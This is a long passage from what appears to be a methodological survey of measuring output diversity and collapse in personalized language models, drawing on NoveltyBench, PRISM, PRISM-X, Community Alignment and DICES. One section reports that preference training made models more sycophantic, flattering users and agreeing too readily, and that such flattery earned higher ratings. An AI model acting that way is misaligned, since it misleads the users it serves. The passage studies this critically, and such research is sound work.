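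The choice of the other user has a large effect on the result. Ben's profile differs from Ana's in its topics as well as its owner, so a random swap can't separate the effects of the two. In Romanova and colleagues' test, replacing a user's own history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. The drop was 3.6 points with a history from someone with similar reading, and 0.9 with a synthetic history matched on category and text similarity. Category labels alone, with no article text, reproduced 86% of the gap from the random swap. For users absent from training, their own history had an advantage of 0.65 points over a similar user's, too small to distinguish from zero.

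*Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a finer control, replacing one of the user's records with another user's record that has similar content and is about as relevant to the question. For the dinner prompt, the equivalent would be swapping Ana's profile for that of Chloe, who is also a vegetarian. If the distribution of dishes stays the same, the model has adapted to vegetarians rather than to Ana in particular.

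### The model before preference training

Earlier versions of a personalized model can show whether its answers had already narrowed before personalization. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used Olmo 3, an open model with a released copy from each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were.

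| Version of Olmo 3 | Lost in supervised fine-tuning | Lost in preference training | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reason before answering | 62% | 4% | 38% |
| Trained to answer directly | 38% | 23% | 34% |

The percentages are shares of the base model's diversity, and a final stage of reinforcement learning changed them by a few points. The preference training was direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Comparing the reasoning version only with its copy from just before preference training would have missed almost all of the loss of diversity, so a researcher also needs the base model as a control.

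Much of the base model's variety consists of bad answers, so it is not a target. According to *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the base version of Llama-3-8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the version trained to be helpful, but the trained version's answers scored 5.95 times as high for quality. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted variety only among answers of adequate quality and found more of it in trained models than in base models. Preference-tuned models gave more repetitive good answers than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but they gave enough additional good answers to make up for it.

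Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost diversity was worth having by remeasuring diversity among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the model had mostly lost variety among good answers. On short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest came from removing errors.

### When two answers count as different

All of these comparisons need a rule for when two answers are different, and people who work with text have no standard one. One of Reif and colleagues' interviewees had a model write stories about a boy and a pet. The plots varied, but the boy was always named Joe and the dog Fido, and the interviewee wasn't sure whether to call the stories similar.

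*NoveltyBench* counts two answers as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with only its character names changed still counts as the same story, while a new plot with the same characters is probably a different one. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers this way and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The software compares each new answer with a random member of each existing class and puts it in the first class that matches, or in a new class if none does. The benchmark measures diversity as the number of classes among k answers.

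On the 100 remaining pairs, the classifier agreed with people 79% of the time. Errors at that rate can hide collapse. Suppose Ana gets the same dinner idea ten times in different words, and the classifier wrongly separates a matching pair 21% of the time. If the errors are independent, the classifier has an 88% chance of counting more than one idea.

*NoveltyBench* also scores novelty and quality together. A reward model gives each answer a quality between 1 and 10, and an answer that repeats an earlier one earns nothing. The benchmark assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another, so later answers count for less:

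utility = sum of 0.8^(i−1) × quality of answer i, over new answers only ÷ sum of 0.8^(i−1), over all answers

Ten different dishes, each of quality 8, receive a joint score of 8, while one such dish repeated ten times receives 1.8. This score, called utility, separated models that had similar novelty. Among the 20 models in the study, Llama 3.2 1B had the most distinct answers, 6.74 out of ten, but a utility of 2.81. Gemma 2 2B had 5.66 distinct answers and a utility of 4.63.

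The joint score can still reward poor variety. Ten different dishes of quality 2 score 2, slightly more than the good dish repeated ten times. A researcher can avoid this by setting a minimum quality and counting only the answers that reach it. For a personalized model, the minimum also has to depend on the user. A general reward model might rate a steak recipe highly, but the recipe adds nothing to the choices of a vegetarian like Ana. If the minimum were the same for everyone, a model that ignores its users could again score highest, as it did on alpha in the dinner example.

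### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Average similarity between embeddings doesn't require classes, but it is hard to interpret without a reference point. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real users and had each model answer a selection of them 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. For comparison, pairs of answers to different queries had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. They concluded that models repeat themselves and that different models give similar answers.

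Almost any sensible set of answers to one question would be more alike than that, because the answers share a topic. In the re-examination cited in the previous section, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. They looked for such pairs in answers shared by Jiang and colleagues. Of the pairs identified by having a language model label the ideas, 20% had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 32% of those identified by having an algorithm group the embeddings.

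A similarity above 0.8 therefore does not show that two answers contain the same idea. Still, 61.2% of same-query pairs in the original study were above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the convergence is real but smaller than it first appeared.

They also point out that the original study had no human answers to compare with. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, provide human answers to a different set of 390 prompts in 13 languages. Two people's answers had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for two different models and 0.857 for one model answering twice. The fair comparison is between different people and different models, and the models' answers were more alike. The 0.857 has no human equivalent because a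 person who answers the same question again remembers the first answer. Low similarity can also be misleading. Davey and colleagues found that very small models looked diverse in Japanese and Basque because they produced incoherent strings.

The same caution applies to similarity within one user's answers. Ana's dinner ideas share a prompt and a profile, and all of them should be meat-free and probably spicy. Two different dishes for her may therefore be more alike than the different-idea pairs above, which had a median similarity of about 0.7. To find the right reference point, a researcher can label a sample of Ana's answers by dish and measure the similarity of pairs with different labels. The labels are also worth reporting because, as Schaeffer and colleagues note, an average near 0.8 could come from many rewordings of one idea, or from one dominant idea with a few real alternatives.

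Measures of overlap between users also need reference points. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to each query and found that these came from about 8 of 25 models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that the count would be 1 if no model's answers overlapped with another's and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. A researcher who counted users instead of models would need both limits to interpret the result.

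### Where the same answer is correct

Low diversity is a fault only if the task allows several good answers. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into eight categories by what should vary. A factual question with one right answer should get the same answer every time. A mathematics problem should get the same result, though the method can vary. The answers themselves can differ when the task asks for any one of several correct facts, a random choice, a design, an explanation of history, creative writing or advice.

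Ignoring these categories can produce unwanted variety. When Jain and colleagues used high temperatures or general requests for diversity, models gave about two different answers in five attempts at questions with one correct answer. With instructions specifying what should vary for each kind of task, three commercial models gave a single answer to those questions and more varied responses on other tasks.

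Knowing the task category also helps in judging whether two answers differ. Jain and colleagues had people compare 105 pairs of answers. Language models that knew the task category had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the people's majority view, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for the *NoveltyBench* classifier. The figures for individual categories are rough because each had only 15 pairs. The choice of judging model can also matter. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, so it is safer to use several.

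Jain and colleagues did not study personalization. Adding users to their scheme gives four cases:

| Request | Should one user's answers vary? | Should answers differ between users? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | No | No |
| Say when the sun sets tonight | No | Yes, if they live in different places |
| Roll a six-sided die | Yes | No, everyone should have the same odds |
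| Suggest a Mother's Day gift | Yes | Yes |

A model that gives each user one fixed answer per question handles the sunset question correctly but not the gift question. An evaluation made up of questions like the sunset one can therefore show that a model uses information about its users, but not whether its outputs have collapsed within users.

### A checklist for evaluations

1. **Repeats:** Did the researchers sample the same prompt for the same user several times, in new conversations and at realistic settings?
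2. **Crossing:** Did every user get the same prompts?
3. **Noise:** Did the researchers subtract the differences between users that sampling alone would produce?
4. **Controls:** Did they compare the results with no user information, with a similar user's information and with earlier versions of the model?
5. **Differences:** How did they decide that two answers were different, and did people check the rule?
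6. **Quality:** Did they count only answers that would suit the user who received them?
7. **Task:** Did the prompts leave room for several good answers for one user?
8. **Reporting:** Did they report within-user and between-user diversity separately, along with how many users got only one answer?

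## Real people rating chatbot replies in PRISM and PRISM-X

PRISM is a public dataset that links ratings of chatbot replies to detailed profiles of the raters, so developers can use it to train models on individual preferences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected it in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). It contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings of replies from 21 language models. The sample includes groups matched to the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity, but the full sample leans toward White, Western and educated people, and every participant speaks English.

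Participants first answered a survey about their background, described their values, and wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial.

In the opening turn, the participant wrote a message and up to four randomly chosen models each replied once. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. In every later turn, that model gave two separately sampled replies to the participant's new message, and the participant rated both. The researchers told all the models to keep replies to about 50 words so that length would not affect the ratings.

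The later turns therefore contain repeated answers from one model to the same message from the same person, which most preference datasets lack. These 19,161 turns account for about 38,000 of the ratings, more than half of the total.

### Repeated replies from models without profiles

PRISM can show how much these models vary on average, because the dissimilarity between two replies, averaged over thousands of pairs, estimates Rao's quadratic entropy for one person and one message. A single pair cannot show whether Ana would always get the same answer.

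None of the models received a participant's profile, so their only information about the person was what that person had already written in the conversation. The pairs can therefore serve as a baseline for models without personalization, but they cannot show whether personalization makes answers more repetitive.

The baseline has biases too. A model appears in later turns only if the participant liked its first reply best, so popular models supply more of the pairs. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues also raised the temperature to 1 for models whose two replies were too similar at the default setting, so those pairs probably vary more than the answers that ordinary users of the same models received.

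The scores within a turn were closer together in later turns than in opening turns. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues attribute this to one model's replies being more alike than different models' replies. But part of the difference arises because they measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in a turn, and opening turns had four scores while later turns had two. With normally distributed scores, the expected gap among four is about 1.8 times the expected gap between two, even if all the replies come from the same source. Comparing the texts themselves would avoid this problem.

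### Different people asked different questions

PRISM is much less useful for measuring differences between users, because participants wrote their own prompts, so differences in topic can look like differences in taste. In the American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's top choice in the opening turn. Differences in taste probably explain some of this variation, but the same person might also have chosen a different model after asking a different question.

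Adjusting for demographics would not solve the problem. On average, age, gender, ethnicity, religion, region and the type of conversation together explained only 3% of the variation in whether people raised a given topic, and at most they explained 11%.

Some participants happened to ask the same thing. A search for closely matching messages found 273 groups averaging 3.8 messages each, or about 1,000 of the 8,011 opening messages. A stricter search left about 560 messages, and its three largest groups were greetings such as "Hello". Fourteen people asked whether God exists, half of them religious and half not. These groups are useful for studying disagreement, but the people in them are not a random sample because they chose their own questions.

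In 40 cases, at least two people rated exactly the same reply to the same message. The gap between the highest and lowest rating averaged 35.4 points, so people can disagree widely about a reply to the same prompt. However, many of these cases were greetings, and some of the gap may come from people using the slider differently.

### What near-tied ratings reveal

PRISM's scores show when a person rates two replies almost equally, which a record of only the favorite reply would miss. If Ana gives the lentil curry reply 88 and the chickpea stew reply 86, she might be happy with either.

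To judge what size of gap between ratings is meaningful, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues looked for cases where one person rated an identical reply more than once. They found 44, usually because two versions of the same model gave the same answer. The ratings differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1, and the researchers recommend treating gaps of less than 5 to 10 points as ties. Nearly all the duplicates appeared on the same screen, where people could see that they matched, so ratings of the same reply on different days would probably differ more.

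The gap between two scores does not show whether a person would accept both replies. One participant asked how to get someone to like them romantically, received the same refusal from two versions of Claude, and gave each a 6. Scores can also tie at 50 because the participant never moved the slider. Even when both scores are high, the replies might express the same idea in different words. Conversely, a person who gives two replies 95 and 75 may be satisfied with both despite the large gap.

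Ratings from the opening turn can give a rough minimum for how many different answers a person would accept. If someone rates each of three clearly different dinner ideas above 80, they would probably accept at least three answers. The count cannot go above four, and it misses any good answer that no model offered. The cutoff would also have to vary by person. Eight participants who wrote "hello" and got the same offer of assistance rated it from 21 to 100.

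PRISM also did not ask whether someone who had seen one reply would benefit from another, which is the test *NoveltyBench* uses for whether two answers differ. Ana could rate two curry recipes highly and still have no use for the second.

### Many people judging the same prompts

Community Alignment, a later dataset, deals with part of this by giving the same prompts to many people. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged the same set of candidate replies for 2,582 of the prompts, whereas each PRISM prompt had one rater. The median participant held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

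Zhang and colleagues also changed how the candidate replies were written, because ordinary sampling often gave people little real choice. They first ran a study of 60 everyday prompts with 15,000 people and 21 models. They classified replies along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. People's preferences were spread over both dimensions, but the models' English replies covered only 41% of them.

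Sampling the same model again added little variety in values. In sets of four replies to one prompt, at least one reply expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across models, and at least one emphasized security 30% of the time. Tests at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 showed no steady improvement. A user who asks again may therefore get a reworded reply that expresses the same values.

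The solution was to ask one model to write several replies at once that "represent diverse values", so that each reply could differ from the others. This raised the two shares to 60% and 53%. In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, people chose among three replies written this way and one ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what models could learn from PRISM's replies. They had a GPT-4o judge relabel the opening replies, always preferring the one closer to a chosen value, and fine-tuned models on those labels. With PRISM's original replies, the judge preferred the model after fine-tuning to the model before fine-tuning only about half the time, no better than chance. With replies that a model had written together as a varied set, this rose to roughly 70–90%. The result shows that people can't express a preference for an answer they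 aren't offered. It doesn't measure the quality of participants' ratings, since the judge supplied the labels.

Community Alignment is less useful for measuring a model's variety. Its candidate replies differ because of a special instruction, so they do not show how much a model's ordinary answers vary, and none of them is personalized.

The choices have a similar limit. Suppose ten people split fairly evenly over four replies. They may have firm and different tastes, or they may like all four equally and pick one at random. We can't tell which is true from one choice per person, so the split doesn't show how much a personalized model's answers should differ between users. PRISM's ratings at least record near ties.

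### Training a model on individual preferences

Almost two years after PRISM, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of its participants, born in 52 countries, for a follow-up experiment called *PRISM-X*. The participants judged models trained on their own earlier ratings. When shown their earlier descriptions of how AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences.

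Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which. The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The pooled model was the same model after direct preference optimization on everyone's PRISM ratings, without information about who gave each rating. The individual model learned from the same ratings but had an embedding for each user. The prompted model was a version of Llama with 8 or 70 billion parameters that received a written description of the user. For some participants the description covered only demographics, and for others it included their stated wishes and a summary of their past choices.

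The individual model used P-DPO, a personalized form of direct preference optimization that Li, Lipton and Leqi proposed in 2024. Each user's embedding takes up ten token positions before the prompt. It is a weighted mix of ten components that all users share, so only the ten weights are specific to each user. Training adjusts these weights, the shared components and the language model together.

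For each pair of replies, let y₁ be the one the user preferred and y₂ the one the user rejected. The margin measures how far training has shifted the model toward y₁ and away from y₂, compared with the original model π₀:

margin(u) = log [π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − log [π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

loss = −½ log σ(½ margin(u)) − ½ log σ(½ margin(u₀))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the margins grow. The second term uses u₀, a generic user whose embedding is also used for people the model has not seen. The factors of ½ outside the logarithms weight the real and generic users equally, and those inside control how closely the model stays to the original.

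This loss does not reward variety or account for how close the two ratings were. If Ana rated curry 88 and stew 86, that pair would count as much toward preferring curry as a pair rated 88 and 5. Training could therefore turn a near tie into a strong preference for one answer.

### What the returning participants preferred

Each participant completed four trials, one for each of PRISM's conversation types and one about emotional wellbeing. They wrote an opening message, saw one reply from each of four models, and chose their favorite. They then talked with all four models for at least two minutes, and ranked and rated the conversations.

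| Model | Share of first-turn choices | Conversation rating, compared with base | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 points | 355 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | 355 characters |
| Base | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | 262 characters |

Most of the improvement came from training on PRISM ratings in general, and individual data added little. The difference between the individual and pooled models in first-turn choices fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.054). After full conversations, participants rated the individual model 1.46 points higher on the 100-point scale, a significant difference, but did not rank it first significantly more often. They would have paid about 10 cents a week more for it.

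One possible reason for the small gain is that PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. The pooled model has no information about who wrote a prompt, but it can learn which replies people like for a given kind of question. If participants returned to the same subjects in the same style, their prompts would contain much of the information an embedding could add. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already be "locally personalised" in this way. Testing this would require pairing the same prompt with several users' embeddings.

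Participants also said which first reply felt most personalized, and 79.4% of the time they chose the one they liked best. This makes it hard to tell whether they had noticed real personalization or just liked the reply.

The prompted model's poor result may not apply to commercial assistants, which use stronger models. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues note that they did not optimize their prompts.

### Longer and more flattering replies

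Length explains part of the trained models' success. Every extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being the favorite by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted model was no longer significantly less popular than the base model in choices and rankings, and the pooled model's advantage shrank considerably. The individual model kept a significant lead over the base model, so its embeddings may capture some preferences other than length.

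Training also made the replies more sycophantic, meaning that they agreed with and flattered users too readily. GPT-5.4 graded sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, and the two trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two. The trained models also gave more specific replies and behaved more like a friend than a tool. Among replies of the same length with similar scores on the other traits, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher.

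This matters for measuring between-user diversity because a model that repeats the opinions in each user's profile would score well. People with opposing views would get opposing answers to the same question, but each user would see only opinions they already hold.

### GPT-4o in the role of the user

Human ratings are expensive, so many researchers have a language model play the user instead. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and stated wishes for AI. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's four real conversations. In the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

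The table compares these rankings with the participants' own. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and averages 0 for random rankings. To set a ceiling, the researchers converted each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave directly.

| Source of the ranking | Same favorite as the participant | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
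| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Random order | 25% | 0 |

The simulated rankings looked much better when averaged over all participants. The models' overall strengths in the simulated and human rankings had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. However, these correlations rest on only four models, and the version given the real conversations wrongly ranked the pooled model above the individual one. That comparison measures the value of individual data.

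The order in which the models appeared also strongly affected GPT-4o's rankings. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. People ranked the model in each of the four positions best between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues randomized the order, so this bias mostly canceled out in the averages, but it made individual judgments less reliable.

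The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones. The researchers measured this by embedding everything a user wrote in a conversation, then computing the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of different users in the same type of conversation.

They compared the distances for real and simulated users with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 to 1 and was above 0.90 for all four types of conversation. So each type has a distance below which more than 90% of simulated pairs fall, but fewer than 10% of real pairs. The difference was largest in conversations about emotional wellbeing.

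A high D means that the two sets of distances barely overlap. It does not measure how far apart they are or how many times more varied the real users were. The simulated users also ran at a temperature of 0.1, so their outputs varied little by chance. A higher temperature would probably have increased the distances between them, but the added randomness would not have made them better imitations of different people.

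GPT-4o and the real participants also chose different topics. GPT-4o tended toward general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Only real participants brought up abortion, British immigration or events after GPT-4o's training data ended.

Kirk, Leqi and colleagues also report lower "within-user diversity" for simulated users, but they use the term for how much one user's messages differ across types of conversation, not how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ. Both of their diversity measures apply to users' messages rather than the models' replies.

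Simulated users can still distort a test of the models' replies. The models were more sycophantic and more opinionated when GPT-4o played the user than when real people did, partly because GPT-4o wrote differently. If an evaluation used such simulated users to write its prompts, the narrower range of prompts could make the models' answers look less varied than with real users. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues simulated users with a common but simple method and an older model, and better simulators may distort the results less.

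### Whether one reply could reveal collapse

PRISM-X could not have detected collapse within users, because each model gave only one reply to each message. Participants could even have favored a collapsed model. Suppose the individual model has four good dinner ideas for Ana and picks one at random, while a collapsed version always gives her the first. Both versions have the same chance of being her favorite if she likes all four ideas equally, but the collapsed version has a better chance if she likes the first idea best.

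The longer conversations do not solve this, since each further reply responds to a new message. PRISM-X left out the step in PRISM where one model answers the same message twice. A researcher with access to the trained models could collect repeated answers without recruiting more participants, by sending each stored opening message to the individual model ten times with the embedding of the participant who wrote it. Doing the same with the pooled and base models would show whether individual training had made the answers more repetitive.

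Sending the same message with other participants' embeddings would make this a crossed design and measure between-user diversity. If the answers barely changed, that would help explain why individual data added so little. The researcher would need the participants again only to check whether the additional answers suited them.

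## Safety raters' agreement within and between groups in DICES

Most PRISM participants judged replies to their own messages, so researchers can rarely compare two people's views of the same text. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) instead had dozens of people judge each conversation. They drew two sets of conversations from about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer.

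| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173 in the United States and India (13 later removed) | 123 in the United States (19 later removed) |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 104, after removals |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Conversations per rater | Some | All |
| Main groups | Country, gender | Race or ethnicity, age, gender |

Most projects of this kind use only three to five raters per item.

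The raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation by answering questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and policy violations such as endorsing a product. A single "yes" made a rater's overall judgment "unsafe". If there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", the judgment was "unsure", and otherwise it was "safe". Two raters can therefore both judge a reply "unsafe" for different reasons. In DICES-350, just over 60% of the overall judgments were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

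### Many people judging one conversation

In one DICES conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully offered to wait. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. All the raters judged the same text, so differences in topic cannot explain the gap, although they could in PRISM.

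With many raters per group, we can also see how much people disagree within each group. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to illustrate a racial difference, but almost a third of Black raters did not call it unsafe, and more than a third of White raters did. If we weight the two groups equally and count each judgment as either unsafe or not, the effective number of judgments, which can be at most 2, is 1.88 within groups and 1.06 between groups. Most of the variety is therefore within the groups.

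### How GRASP measures agreement

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a way to compare agreement within and between groups over a whole dataset. They first measure in-group cohesion, or how much a group's members agree with each other. Their main measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

in-group cohesion = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

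Observed disagreement is how often two members of the group judge the same conversation differently. Expected disagreement is how often they would differ if each rater kept the same mix of judgments but assigned them to conversations at random. Cohesion is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Without this correction for chance, two people who call nearly everything safe would seem to agree closely, even if they objected to different conversations.

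Cross-group cohesion uses the same formula, but each pair has one rater from the group and one from outside it. The group association index (GAI) is the ratio of the two:

GAI = in-group cohesion / cross-group cohesion

A GAI above 1 means that group members agree more with each other than with outsiders, and a GAI below 1 means the reverse. At 1, they agree equally with both, whether overall agreement is high or low.

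Suppose two groups of three raters judge four conversations. The raters in each group appear in the same order in every row.

| Conversation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe, unsafe, unsafe | unsafe, unsafe, unsafe |
| 2 | unsafe, unsafe, safe | safe, safe, safe |
| 3 | safe, safe, safe | unsafe, unsafe, safe |
| 4 | safe, safe, unsafe | safe, safe, unsafe |

Every rater calls two of the four conversations unsafe, so the expected disagreement is 1/2 for any pair. Each group's three pairs of raters make 12 comparisons over the four conversations and disagree in four of them, so in-group cohesion is 1 − (1/3)/(1/2), or 1/3, in both groups. Between the groups, raters disagree in 16 of 36 comparisons, so cross-group cohesion is 1/9. The GAI is therefore 3.

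That large value may not reflect a group effect, because small groups can produce large values by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues check for this with a permutation test. They shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leave each rater's judgments unchanged, and recompute the measure many times. A result is significant if few shuffles give a value as extreme as the real one. In the example, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six people form group A. Twelve of them give a GAI of 3 and the other eight give 0, so the result is no evidence that the group label matters.

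### Which groups agreed most

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied these measures to the 104 remaining raters in DICES-350.

| Group | Raters | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
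| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Latine women (women of Latin American descent) had the highest in-group cohesion. Asian women had the lowest value that differed significantly from chance. The group of four multiracial women had a lower value, 0.041, but with so few raters it was not significant.

Neither men, women, nor any age group had significantly unusual cohesion overall, but men and women differed within racial groups. Men agreed with each other more than women did among White and Asian raters, while the reverse was true among Black and Latine raters. These differences largely cancel out in groups defined by gender alone. Similarly, the figure for White raters as a whole is modest despite a large gap between White men and White women.

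These findings are tentative because the groups are small and the researchers tested many of them. Of the results on these three measures, only the high GAI of White men and the high cross-group cohesion of Latine women remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

The ranking also depends on the correction for chance. White men called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe, which gave them the highest raw agreement. On average, 84% of them gave their group's most common judgment, compared with 63% of Asian women. Prabhakaran and colleagues also report an entropy-based measure, which converts to an effective number of judgments per conversation of about 1.5 for White men and 2.2 for Asian women, out of a possible 3. Raw agreement measures how varied a group's judgments are, whereas correcting for chance shows whether its members object to the same conversations.

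Homan and colleagues used a different method on both DICES sets together, modeling how likely each person was to call a conversation unsafe. They also found little clear effect of race or gender alone. When they considered race and gender together, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call conversations unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Younger raters were more likely to do so than older ones, although no age group had unusual cohesion in GRASP. These results are compatible because a group's members can be stricter on average without agreeing more closely about which conversations are unsafe.

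A political group's overall score can also hide differences of this kind within the group. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya et al., 2024) applied GRASP to ratings of how offensive YouTube comments were. Republicans as a whole had a GAI of 0.90, while Republican women had a GAI of 1.43, the highest of any group.

### Disagreement, inconsistency and varied outputs

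Low cohesion in DICES means different raters gave different judgments. Some of that disagreement may come from inconsistency, since a rater who calls a reply unsafe today might call it safe next week. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that researchers should also measure this inconsistency by asking the same rater to judge the same item again.

DICES offers little evidence on whether individual raters are consistent. DICES-990 combines two rounds of ratings of the same conversations, and 13 people took part in both, but Homan and colleagues do not report whether those people were consistent. In their simplest model, differences between conversations and in raters' general strictness accounted for about 59% of the variation in judgments. The remaining 41% includes both inconsistency and sincere reactions to particular conversations.

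Inconsistency can also distort comparisons between groups. In the example above, suppose each judgment in group A has a 10% chance of being flipped by mistake. On average, in-group cohesion would fall from 0.33 to 0.21 and cross-group cohesion from 0.11 to 0.09. The GAI would be about 2.4 instead of 3, although nobody's opinion changed. The low GAI of Asian women could therefore reflect real differences of opinion or a few careless raters among the nine.

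Aroyo and colleagues removed people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues add that a rater's work could also be inspected if they disagreed with others unusually often. This screening probably removed some careless ratings, but it could also have removed people with sincere minority views, which would make the remaining raters more cohesive than the original pool.

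Disagreement and inconsistency among raters do not show how varied a model's outputs are. Each DICES conversation has one fixed final reply, so there are no repeated answers to compare. The chatbot also had no profile of the raters, so its outputs were not personalized.

### A human reference for group labels

DICES can help researchers judge whether a model relies too heavily on group labels. A researcher could give a model the demographic profile of each rater in DICES-350, have it judge the same conversations, and apply GRASP to the results. If the model produced the same judgments for every Latine woman, their in-group cohesion would be 1, far above the 0.238 of the real women, which would show that the model had missed the disagreement within the group. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for how well language models simulate people, already includes DICES-990 judgments, with raters grouped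 by country, age, gender and education.

Several analyses suggest that a demographic label should have only a limited effect. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found that age, gender and ethnicity together explained 7.4% of the variance in general strictness between DICES-990 raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also reports a weak demographic signal in DICES.

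In the example with two groups, every rater is equally strict, so this measure of general strictness would show no difference between the groups even though they object to different conversations. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at individual conversations, and estimated that for 130 of the 990, a majority would call the reply unsafe in one cultural group but not in the other. These cultural groups correspond to the American and Indian raters, and the Indian raters were the ones who objected in 107 of the 130 cases. The count depends on how much certainty the researchers require. Over all their datasets, a stricter threshold reduced the share of such items from about 10% to 3%. A model that ignored country would miss these differences, even if country had little effect on how most conversations were rated.

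DICES can serve as a reference only for similar judgments. Prabhakaran and colleagues analyzed how raters from eight world regions judged the offensiveness of social media posts, and found a significant GAI for most regions and for two of the three age groups. Neither dataset can show how much dinner ideas should differ between groups.

Matching the human level of disagreement would also not show whether a model's answers vary for one person, because measuring that variation requires several judgments from each simulated person.

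## Benchmarks that score one preferred answer

DICES needed dozens of human judgments for every conversation. Many tests of personalized models avoid collecting so many by simulating users or writing down in advance what each user wants. A simulated user can judge any number of answers, so it would be easy to sample several answers to the same prompt for each user. However, the benchmarks below mostly score a single answer or a judgment of which of two stored answers a user would prefer.

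### Where the preferences come from

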